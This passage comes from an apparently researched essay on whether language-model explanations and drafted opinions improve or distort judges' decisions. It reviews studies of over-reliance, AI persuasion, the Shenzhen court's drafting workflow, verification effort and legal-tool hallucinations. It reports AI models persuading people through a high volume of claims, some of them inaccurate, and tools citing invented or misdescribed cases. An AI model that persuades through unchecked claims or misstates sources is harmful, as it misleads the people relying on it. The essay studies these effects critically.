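Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without links, adding an explanation raised the rating to 5.5 for both right answers (from 2.6) and wrong ones (from 2.8). It also lowered the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a right answer from 71% to 28%. In a final questionnaire, 28 people wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one called such answers "too hard to trust".

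An earlier fact-checking study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, with 16 people per condition, had similar results. According to Kim and colleagues, it also found that explanations from a language model increased reliance on wrong answers.

This mechanism should be weaker in a courtroom, because judges regularly read well-argued briefs for the losing side.

### Longer answers and more claims

People may also mistake longer answers for more accurate ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. Some responses were long (a median of 115 words from GPT-3.5), some were short (34 words), and others gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

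Short explanations made people more confident in the answer than the bare sentence did, and long explanations made them more confident still. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When their confidence was used to predict which answers were right, the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare sentence, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

The researchers also had the probability that each model assigned to its own answer, which participants never saw. In the multiple-choice task, GPT-3.5's probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.59 for people who read its ordinary explanations. In that task, the probability was a better guide to whether to trust an answer than the judgment people formed from reading the explanation. People got somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones when "I am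 not sure" appeared on the answers to which the model gave a low probability, but their own answers to the questions did not improve.

Steyvers and colleagues mainly measured confidence rather than switching, and the models they used (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are long out of date. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a human or an AI, and rated it again.

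People who spoke with ordinary online workers moved 4.7 points further toward the proposal than people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics. Professional canvassers moved people 6.9 points, elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, moved them 8.3, and the AI models moved them about 13. Among people who had opposed the proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who spoke with canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7p more on average than a control group, and those who spoke with an AI gave about 21p more.

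The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models only tied with debaters who had received eight hours of coaching. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

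Participants hardly noticed the inaccuracies. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up was 0.05. The link between claims and persuasion is based on only 13 group averages. The limit also changed length and speed along with the number of claims, so the experiments can't show that the number of claims alone caused the difference in persuasion. But the results fit Steyvers and colleagues' finding, with much weaker models, that readers respond to quantity and find it hard to judge quality.

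### Persuading the public and advising a judge

The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study heard only one side, had no decision to sign, and gave ratings that had no right answer. The researchers had also told the models to persuade them. A judge usually asks a research tool for an analysis, and she reads it at her own pace after lawyers for both sides have criticized each other's case.

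Some apparent differences between a judge and the people in the experiments protect the judge less than they seem to. Among people who rated the proposals again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading hardly matters for a judge who signs the order the same week, though it matters a great deal for an election campaign. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). But nobody in the sample knew their subject as well as a judge knows bail law, so this is weak evidence about real expertise.

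Judges also do not always hear both sides. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that defendants respond in only 6% of the debt collection cases filed in the Los Angeles County Superior Court. If a tool drafts an order for the creditor in a case where the defendant has not responded, the judge will have no opposing brief.

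A judge may also be more easily misled by a language model's memo than by a brief, although the first view treats the two alike. She discounts a brief partly because she knows who paid for it. A memo from the court's own system has no client, so she might reasonably read it less skeptically, as she would a clerk's memo.

The other experiments are even weaker evidence about judges, because most of their participants knew little about the questions they were asked. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice tasks, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People who know so little about a subject have good reason to rely on whatever answer they are given. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports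 a small study of visual puzzles in which each extra point of a participant's confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42%. Judges are usually confident about the law, so they should switch to the AI's answer less often than these experiments suggest, even if written reasons raise the rate.

### Arguments for both sides

A third possible mechanism is that reading reasons for one answer makes it harder to think of reasons for another. Someone who has just read four arguments for the claimant, for example, is less likely to think of one for the defendant. If so, over-reliance should fall when readers also see the opposing case, which the adversarial system already provides.

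Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on high-school graduates, using hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight questions. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its working before it answers, had answered four of them correctly and four incorrectly. Each group had 25 people. One group saw only the model's answer, and the others also saw either its full working, a summary of that working, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

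People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. (The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the accuracy rates in the paper.) Adding an argument for the answer raised these shares to 75% and 58%. With arguments both for and against, the shares were 68% and 47%. Only this version clearly raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided ones help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

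Their data support this less firmly than they suggest. Showing the model's full working produced the same overall accuracy as showing two-sided arguments, 60.4%. By their measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, the group that saw no explanation did worst, at 47.3%. The argument for the answer led people to accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers by more. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be chance. Bansal and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison using LSAT questions and much larger groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between people who saw arguments for the AI's top two answers and people who saw an argument for one.

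Kim and colleagues found that readers sometimes also protect themselves by noticing contradictions. Three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People went along with 69.7% of the contradictory explanations and 83.3% of the consistent ones, so at least some participants read the argument and checked it. However, the contradictions occurred naturally in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Better models presumably contradict themselves less, which would make their remaining mistakes harder to notice.

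Links had a similar effect. Adding them to wrong answers that had no explanation lowered agreement from 78.2% to 68.2%, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. But when a response already had links, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by almost 9 percentage points and with right answers by under 7. The difference between these increases is too small to rule out chance. Still, this may be the most relevant comparison in the experiment, because legal research tools usually supply both links and explanations.

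The reader's own opinion also matters. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people judged chains of reasoning that contained planted errors. Those who agreed with the model's verdict were less likely to notice the errors and trusted the model more. Readers could miss omitted steps because the steps seemed too obvious to mention. A lawyer's brief can have the same gaps, but the opposing lawyer is paid to find them.

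None of these experiments gave a one-sided argument to somebody who had already read both sides. A judge in a contested case usually has, so crowding out might be much weaker for her. It might also depend on whether she reads the memo before the briefs, when it could shape how she reads both of them, or after, when it is the last thing she reads.

### Explanations that changed nothing, or helped

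The broadest evidence against the second view comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI's help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to put less effort into explanations and study other things.

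The meta-analysis measured how well people performed, not how often they switched, so this result does not refute the second view. In Bansal and colleagues' LSAT task, explanations changed what people did but left overall accuracy about the same, which an analysis of accuracy would count as no effect. The pooled experiments also end about seven months after ChatGPT's release, so few can have tested pages of argument from a language model. The null result does count against the stronger fear that explanations reliably make decisions worse.

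Cohen and colleagues' LSAT study is harder to reconcile with the second view. It gave 80 people ten questions each, along with GPT-5's answers, 60% of which were right. Three groups also saw additional material. In the table, "corrected" means that a person rejected GPT-5's wrong answer and chose the right one.

| What participants saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
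|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Plus a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Plus an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Plus GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons of prose with a number on the same questions. People followed right answers far more often when they had reasons than when they had probabilities, which supports half of the second view. But they also corrected more of the wrong answers after reading GPT-5's arguments for them, which contradicts the other half. Even the explanations adapted from Bansal and colleagues' materials, which had increased over-reliance in 2020, seemed to help a little here.

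One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it. A reader who follows GPT-5's explanation step by step can see where it goes wrong, whereas a legal memo depends on cases and records that the judge may not have open. Each group also had only 20 people, and the paper reports the same test statistic for error correction and for overall accuracy, so one may be a copying mistake. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

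On visual puzzles, the same researchers found a pattern closer to what the second view predicts. People who saw explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 84.2% of right answers but corrected only 16.2% of wrong ones. People who saw probabilities followed 75.8% of right answers and corrected 37.5% of wrong ones. These differences were not statistically significant, and the probabilities came from a different model, which may have made different kinds of mistakes.

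In the researchers' smallest study, 27 people solved such puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation next made them more confident but didn't persuade them further, and their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

Explaining a risk score does not seem to have much effect on judges either. In the laboratory study of the PSA mentioned earlier, eight state judges saw how the recommendation would change if certain facts about the defendant were different. They ignored this, saying they had to decide about the actual defendant. But those explanations were about the tool and gave the judges no reason to release or detain anyone, whereas the second view concerns reasons about the case.

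### When following the advice more often is an improvement

The net-change formula given earlier implies that an equal rise in switching to right and wrong advice harms the courts only if the advice is worse than the judge in the cases where they disagree. In Kim and colleagues' data, explanations increased over-reliance, yet overall accuracy rose slightly, from 48.6% to 49.6%, averaged over the versions with and without links. Theta was right only half the time. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had responded to it in the same way, explanations would have raised accuracy from about 66% to about 73%. Several of these experiments deliberately used an AI that was right about half the time, because researchers need plenty of wrong answers to study over-reliance. They are therefore a poor guide to how much harm the effect does, though they are useful for detecting it.

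Judges know far more than Theta's users did, so persuading them to follow a model's advice can make their decisions less accurate. Take a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, and suppose that the model is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the judge. If the judge is right 85% of the time, the model is right in 61% of their disagreements (0.135 ÷ 0.22). Suppose that written reasons make the judge 10 percentage points more likely to switch to the model's answer when they disagree, whether the model is right or wrong. The court then gains five correct decisions per 1,000. If the judge is right 95% of the time, she is right in 68% of the disagreements, and the same model and reasons lose the court five correct decisions per 1,000. A study that finds written reasoning very persuasive therefore doesn't show that it makes decisions worse, and a model's score on a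 legal exam can't show whether it does without a comparable figure for the judge.

Vaccaro and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging on this point. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore advice. In one set of experiments they describe, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people with the AI's help with 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. If judges are better at law than the model, they may also do better with its help than either would alone.

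The closest legal example also suggests a gain in accuracy. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review requests for default judgment, some of them with recommendations from a language model that cited the case file. The assisted students were about 5 percentage points more accurate. They accepted some wrong recommendations that unassisted students would have caught, but the correct recommendations helped them more. No group saw the recommendations without the explanations and citations, so the experiment can't show how much the written reasons contributed.

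Trained annotators could mostly agree on the answers in that task, such as whether the creditor had filed the suit in time, but much of judging involves questions with no agreed answer, such as how long a first-time burglar should spend in prison. If written reasons make judges switch more often on such questions, nobody can count the changes as corrections or mistakes, and sentences would drift toward whatever the model's reasoning tends to support. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related concern about politics, which is that the companies that build persuasive models can decide which positions those models promote. A court system that gave every judge the same drafting tool would face a version of this problem even if each judge read every draft with care.

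## The view that written reasoning works after the judge has decided

Both views so far assume that a judge reads the advice before deciding. Judges in Shenzhen, China, seem to decide first. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) describes a court there that uses a language model to write judicial opinions, arguably the first in the world to do so systematically. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning based on it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment.

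If most judges use language models this way, a risk score is the wrong comparison. A judge sees a risk score before she decides, so researchers can ask whether it changed her decision. She gets the model's prose afterwards, and it supports what she has already chosen, so she has no contrary advice to switch to. The net-change formula given earlier assumes that advice has no effect when the judge already agrees with it, but on the third view those are the cases to worry about. In Shenzhen's procedure, the judge and the model always agree because the judge tells the model what to conclude.

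Liu and Li expect the procedure to amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what judges already believe. A judge whose first impression is mistaken would read several pages of competent argument for it and become surer of it. Liu said in HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), "It's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want".

A study that counted changed decisions would miss this harm. Suppose a judge's first impression is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. When she writes her own reasons, she notices the problem and reverses herself in 20 of the 100, and she also talks herself out of 5 decisions that were right. She ends with 85 wrong decisions. If a model writes the reasons and she never reverses herself, she ends with 100. The model has cost the court 15 correct decisions, yet a researcher who compared her first and final decisions would find no changes at all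 and might call the tool harmless. To find the loss, the researcher would have to compare her with judges who write for themselves. (The numbers are invented. How often writing changes a judge's mind is unknown.)

### Opinions that won't write

Judges have long reported that writing tests a decision. When they can't write a satisfactory opinion to justify a result, they conclude that something is wrong with the result. Patricia Wald, a federal appeals judge in Washington, wrote in 1995 that it was not so unusual to "switch an originally intended rationale or result in midstream because 'it just won't write'". Liu (2016) quotes her and Richard Posner, another appeals judge, in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, a dissertation on Chinese judges. Posner thought reasoning that seemed sound in the head could look half-baked on paper, because a writer rereads his own words and wonders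 how an audience would react.

A judge who has a model write the opinion loses most of this test. If she asks for an opinion in favor of the claimant, she will usually get a readable one, whether or not the case supports it.

Solovey, Flanagan and Chen heard similar views about writing when they interviewed 12 British judges in three focus groups in 2025 for *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*. Five of the judges sat on the UK Supreme Court, one on the Court of Appeal, five on the High Court and one in a county court. One judge said that thinking the result through "in a human way" was a critical part of writing "the clever bit of a judgement". Another said they would not let anyone else write any part of their judgments. Judicial assistants might analyze the cases or draw up a chronology, but this judge would still go back to the cases and documents.

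The judges did not think every part of a judgment needed this care. One complained that three-quarters of an English judgment consists of the facts, the law and the parties' arguments, and wanted AI to write that and leave the decision to the judge. This may be fairly safe on appeal, where a lower court has already found the facts. But in a trial court, much of the work is deciding whom to believe, and a judge who mostly hears such cases put fact-finding "very much on the human side of the boundary".

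One participating judge hoped that AI would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits the answer one already has in mind, because "the AI doesn't know what you think the answer is." That may be true of a neutral search through a bundle of documents, but a Shenzhen judge gives the model her answer before it writes anything.

Eleven of the 12 judges came from the higher courts, where judges have more time to write, and they were describing their own work. People aren't always right about how they reach decisions, so these accounts are better evidence of what judges value in writing than of how often writing corrects their mistakes.

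### Experiments on reasons and decisions

Liu tested how writing out their reasons affected judges in Zhejiang province who were attending training courses in 2016. The study did not involve AI. In one case, a poor man rushing his pregnant wife to the hospital on a motorcycle hit someone, who spent 56 days in the hospital. The law required him to pay all the victim's lost income, which was more than he could easily afford. Some judges gave their verdict and then wrote their reasons, while others wrote their reasons first.

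Of the judges who decided first, 31.8% (14 of 44) ordered full compensation, compared with 64.8% (24 of 37) of those who wrote first. The difference is about 33 percentage points, but with so few judges the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 54. The judges who decided first were also more confident in their decisions (69.4% compared with 56.3%).

Both groups wrote reasons, so the order made the difference. Liu thinks the judges who decided first convinced themselves as they wrote, which is close to what the third view predicts. But writing first could also have caused the gap in confidence by making the other judges doubtful. Liu recorded the verdicts of the judges who decided first before they wrote anything, so the experiment could not detect a judge changing her mind halfway through an opinion, as Wald described.

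A second experiment, with 145 judges, tested whether writing protects against the influence of an irrelevant fact. In the case, three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them and hit the motorcycle, and one of the men later died. The judges had to decide whether she had gone beyond self-defense. Half of the judges also learned that she was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which another court would handle separately.

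| Procedure | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Average sentence, no bribe mentioned | Judges' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 71.6% |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 64.4% |
| Wait one minute first | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 65.7% |

Mentioning the bribe added 1.3 years to the average sentence when judges decided directly, and about a third of a year when they wrote reasons first. Making judges wait one minute reduced the effect just as much, though neither reduction was statistically significant at the 5% level. If the result holds up, much of the benefit of writing may come from having to stop and think, and a court that used a model for drafting could keep some of that benefit by requiring a pause. But mentioning the bribe still raised the conviction rate by 14 percentage points among judges who waited, about as much as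 among those who decided directly, while it no longer raised the rate among those who wrote first.

Liu also checked that writing doesn't make judges ignore whatever they read. In a theft case, half the judges learned that the defendant had an earlier theft conviction, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. The conviction added about a year to the sentence under all three procedures. Writing first did not lower judges' confidence in this case either.

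In these experiments, writing seems to have moved judges toward what the law required. Katz and Zamir studied the same tendency in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*. According to Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making*, they found that judges who justify a decision in writing rely more on formal legal norms and less on fairness in the individual case. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on one's values. Liu counts full compensation as the right answer in the motorcycle case, but one of the British judges thought that a good judge recognizes when logic is leading to a bad result and finds a humane way out. If a judge can't write the opinion she wanted, her decision may have been mistaken, or it may have been merciful in a way that is hard to justify in legal terms.

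A later article, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), comes closest to testing what happens when someone else writes the reasons. It added a study in which judges delegated the writing, much as American judges have their law clerks draft opinions, and delegation reinforced the judges' biases. If delegating to a language model has the same effect, the third view is right about the harm.

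Liu and Li later tested their prediction about AI in an experiment with real judges. Their abstract describes the result only as "mixed evidence" and doesn't give the number of judges, the design or the size of any effect. "Mixed" could mean that the effect appeared for only some outcomes or in only some cases. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the prediction.

### Clerks, templates and the other side

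One reply is that many judges had stopped writing their own reasons long before language models arrived. American judges often start from a clerk's draft, and courts with heavy caseloads rely on templates. Katz and Zamir point out that many decisions come with no detailed reasons, or none at all. A judge who used to sign a one-line order might even think harder when given a model's draft, because she would have an argument to read and possibly disagree with. Among the British judges, most of those on the Supreme Court wanted to keep writing for themselves, but participants thought help with first drafts could make sense in high-volume courts.

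This reply limits the harm to places where judges would otherwise have written their own reasons. It is less reassuring about clerks, since Liu's delegation study suggests that handing the reasons to a clerk already does some harm. Still, a clerk who spends two days failing to make an opinion work can tell the judge so, and a good judge will listen. A model could in principle report the same problem, but somebody would have to ask it how weak the argument is, and a judge who only wants her decision written up has little reason to ask.

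Judges who delegate today also mostly learned the job by writing. One participant in Solovey and colleagues' study worried that junior judges who use AI to generate model answers would never acquire the skills to criticize its work.

The other reply is that a judge who receives a draft for the claimant can ask the same model for the best opinion in favor of the defendant, which would take a clerk days and takes the model a minute or so. Liu cites an experiment by Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues in which car experts who talked through reasons against a suggested price were less influenced by it. Linda Babcock and colleagues got a similar result in 1997 with people assigned to one side of a legal dispute. Asking them to write down the weaknesses of their own case removed their bias in its favor.

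In both experiments, though, people came up with the opposing reasons themselves. Reading a model's list of weaknesses takes less effort and may do less good, for the same reason that reading a model's opinion may do less good than writing one. The experiments on two-sided explanations described under the second view gave inconsistent results. Still, routinely asking the model for the opposing opinion takes almost no effort, and a judge who found that opinion more convincing than the first draft would have regained part of the test that Wald described.

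### Whether judges will keep deciding first

Liu and Li contend that judges typically decide first and will keep doing so however much AI improves, because judges, not machines, are ultimately accountable. Yoo (2025), in *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*, reports similar language from Liu Guixiang, a judge of China's highest court, who stressed that final decisions must rest with humans.

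But accountability requires only that the judge make the final decision. A judge who reads a model's analysis, is persuaded by it and signs the judgment is just as responsible as one who made up her mind before reading it. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a judge to put off reading the analysis, particularly if it became more reliable than her own first impression.

Shenzhen's own system already offers judges help before they decide. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), it analyzes the facts and key issues of a case and provides input during the trial. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that the two most common uses in the American survey described earlier were legal research and document review (15.5%). Judges usually do both before they decide. One of the British judges was "absolutely certain"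 that AI could save 10% of the judge's time by reading the paperwork and suggesting the right answer.

Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who has proposed consulting language models about the ordinary meaning of words, would not ask one for the answer to a case, according to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*. His example of a question about meaning was whether a trampoline counts as "landscaping". In a dispute like that, the meaning of the word may settle most of the case, so a judge who keeps to Newsom's limit could still receive something very close to a recommendation.

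Heavy caseloads also tempt judges to read the draft first. Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reports the Shenzhen court's own figures, which show an average of 744 cases per judge in 2025, or about three every working day. The average was 249 higher than in 2024. The court credits its AI system for the increase, but it had no control group, and because it built the tool in 2024, the baseline year may include some use of it.

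The increase in the court's earlier figures may also partly reflect a fall in the number of judges. In the first full quarter after the system's introduction, judges in civil and commercial cases resolved 49 cases each per month, up 48.5% from 33 a year before. The total number of such cases resolved rose by only 31%, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. If both increases cover the same cases and the same period, about 12% fewer judges were handling them, which would have raised the number per judge even without AI. SRIBD's *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*, from a research institute that works with the court, credits the system with improving both quality and speed in more than 600,000 cases, but includes no measure of quality.

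The people closest to the system don't seem to trust judges to keep deciding first on their own. 孟 and 刘 (2026), in *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, drafted guidelines for the Shenzhen court and its research partners on AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps on their own. (刘 is the Liu of Liu and Li.) They warn that a judge might order an agent to "generate the judgment" and skip the fact-finding and legal reasoning in between. They want courts to build systems that block requests for a suggested ruling or a one-click conclusion and require a human to confirm every key step. Liu and Li's prediction may well come true in Shenzhen, but part of the reason will be that the software blocks any other order.

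Even such software can't detect when a judge makes up her mind. She could enter a decision for the claimant and read the draft, then enter one for the defendant, read that draft, and sign whichever seemed stronger. The log would show a human decision before each draft, although she had used both drafts as advice.

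## Whether judges can catch errors in fluent legal text

A judge who signs a model's draft is responsible for its mistakes, whether she read it before or after making up her mind. On the first view, she is likely to notice them, as she would in a lawyer's brief, while on the second she is likely to miss them because the prose is fluent.

A judge can check a written argument on the day she reads it, by opening the cited case and seeing whether it supports the conclusion. Nobody can check a risk score of 4 at a bail hearing, because its accuracy depends on what the defendant does over the following months. If checking the argument is quick and the judge actually does it, written reasoning could be safer than a risk score.

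### Why checking has to be cheap

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews earlier experiments and argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. In 24 of the 29 tasks it lists from those experiments, the explanation did not allow verification, usually because it only showed which facts had influenced the AI. Four of these 24 tasks involved pretrial detention or predicting reoffending. People working with the AI did better than both the AI alone and people alone in only three of the 24, and in those three they also did so without the explanations. In all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either alone.

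Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and did so after the results were published, so the clean split is weaker evidence than it looks. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports a better test, in which people had to find the way out of mazes. Each maze had four exits, only one of them reachable, and an AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

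In small and medium mazes, highlighting the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, it made them accept wrong exits less often. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to how much effort the highlighting saves. A small maze is easy to solve unaided, so the highlighting saves little effort, but in a large maze following a path is far easier than finding one.

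They then gave other participants the same path in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze. These people accepted wrong exits more often than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as often as those who saw no path at all. They could have caught the mistake by checking the words against the maze, but that took too much effort. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance, which is mildly reassuring about judges, since they have more at stake.

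By the same reasoning, judges may check a more accurate tool less. Suppose checking one claim in a memo takes 15 minutes. If one claim in five is wrong, a judge finds an error every 75 minutes on average. If one in 50 is wrong, finding an error takes her twelve and a half hours. A busy judge might reasonably stop checking at that error rate, and the remaining errors would all go into her orders.

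Legal memos also differ from the mazes because a reader can follow a wrong argument without seeing the error, whereas anyone who followed a wrong path through a maze could see it cross a wall.

### Five kinds of legal error

Suppose a debt buyer (a company that buys unpaid debts) sues over a credit card balance, and a language model writes a memo that favors the company. The memo could be wrong in at least five ways, listed roughly from easiest to hardest to find.

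| Error | Example | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | The memo cites an appeals ruling that does not exist | A search in a legal database, usually under a minute |
| Misread record | The memo puts the last payment in 2022, but the bank statement shows 2019 | A look at the cited page, or a search of the whole file if the memo gives no page |
| Real case misdescribed | The memo cites a ruling as allowing late claims in general, but it allowed only those where the debtor had acknowledged the debt in writing | A close reading of the ruling |
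| Omitted authority | The memo leaves out a newer ruling that narrowed the first one | Doing the legal research again |
| Wrong weighing of factors | The debtor asks to reopen the case, and the memo gives her month's delay more weight than the hospital stay that caused it | Nothing to look up; the judge has to weigh the factors herself |

Links and quotations make the first three errors easier to find. They do little to reveal an omitted authority, because every sentence in the memo can be true and properly cited while the conclusion is wrong. Fok and Weld describe the same problem in a maze with three exits. A path to one exit doesn't show which exit is closest, and they expect that people would need to see the shortest path to all three.

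For the last error, there may be no agreed answer to check against. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from research on group decisions between problems with a demonstrably correct answer, such as a math puzzle, and matters of judgment. Group members can recognize the right solution to a math puzzle when someone proposes it, but they can only agree or disagree about a matter of judgment.

This also makes oversight hard to enforce. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that such bias will be hard to prove in a particular case, partly because for many decisions nobody can tell what the true outcome would have been without it.

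Checking a memo can also lead a judge to the wrong answer. If she finds an invented case, she may reject the memo's conclusion, which could still be right on other grounds. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to work out the answer from scratch, so the memo has saved her no time.

### Two orders that federal judges withdrew

In July 2025, federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew rulings that contained errors from AI tools. Litigants had pointed out the errors, which included made-up quotations, misstated case outcomes and allegations that nobody had made, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

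The judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley made public that October. Julien Neals, the New Jersey judge, wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and against his chambers' policy. Henry Wingate, the Mississippi judge, wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order. Both judges wrote that their rulings went out before the usual review in chambers.

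These are the judges' own explanations of an embarrassing mistake. If they are accurate, the two cases are poor evidence about whether a judge can catch errors in fluent text, because nobody reviewed the drafts before the courts issued them. The cases do show that a court with a sound review procedure can still issue an unreviewed draft.

The errors in these rulings were also mostly of the kinds that are easier to catch. So were those in *Mata v. Avianca*, where a federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted rulings invented by an AI system. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites the case as an example of misplaced reliance. An error becomes known only if somebody finds it, so these cases don't show that language models mainly err by inventing things.

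To take made-up numbers, suppose a thousand AI-assisted orders contain 10 invented cases, 40 misdescribed cases and 50 omitted authorities. If opposing lawyers find 90% of the invented cases, 15% of the misdescribed ones and 4% of the omissions, the public learns of 9, 6 and 2 respectively. Invented cases then make up more than half of the known errors but only a tenth of all errors.

People are also more likely to blame AI for citing a ruling that doesn't exist, which strongly suggests a language model, than for misdescribing a real one, which looks like ordinary carelessness. As the R Street Institute notes, lawyers were overstating arguments and citing irrelevant precedent long before computers. Someone also has to check for errors. Litigants caught them in New Jersey and Mississippi, but if a defendant never responds, there may be nobody to do so.

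### How often legal tools are wrong

The best-known study of how often commercial legal research tools err is *Hallucination-Free?*, which Varun Magesh and colleagues published in 2025. They put about 200 questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve legal sources before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in more than 17% of answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about a third.

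The second half of that definition matters here because it covers a real case cited for a claim it doesn't support. Retrieval makes a tool much less likely to invent a case, but the tool can still misdescribe the cases it retrieves. Magesh and colleagues tested the products in 2024, and some of their questions contained deliberately false premises, so the percentages shouldn't be read as a current tool's error rate on a judge's ordinary questions.

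A 2026 measurement by Worledge and colleagues, whose study of default judgments in Los Angeles came up earlier, covers a narrower task. They compared their tool, which runs on GPT-4.1, with trained annotators on seven legal requirements. The tool was right between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. The simple average is about 93%. With seven answers per file, that is roughly one wrong answer for every two case files.

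### Whether readers use the chance to check

The effort needed to check a tool's output depends heavily on what the tool shows the reader. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the public to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm rated most relevant, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

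| What participants saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 74% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 81% | 83.1% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 40% | 80.8% |

(The third and fourth columns are calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates, on the assumption that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.)

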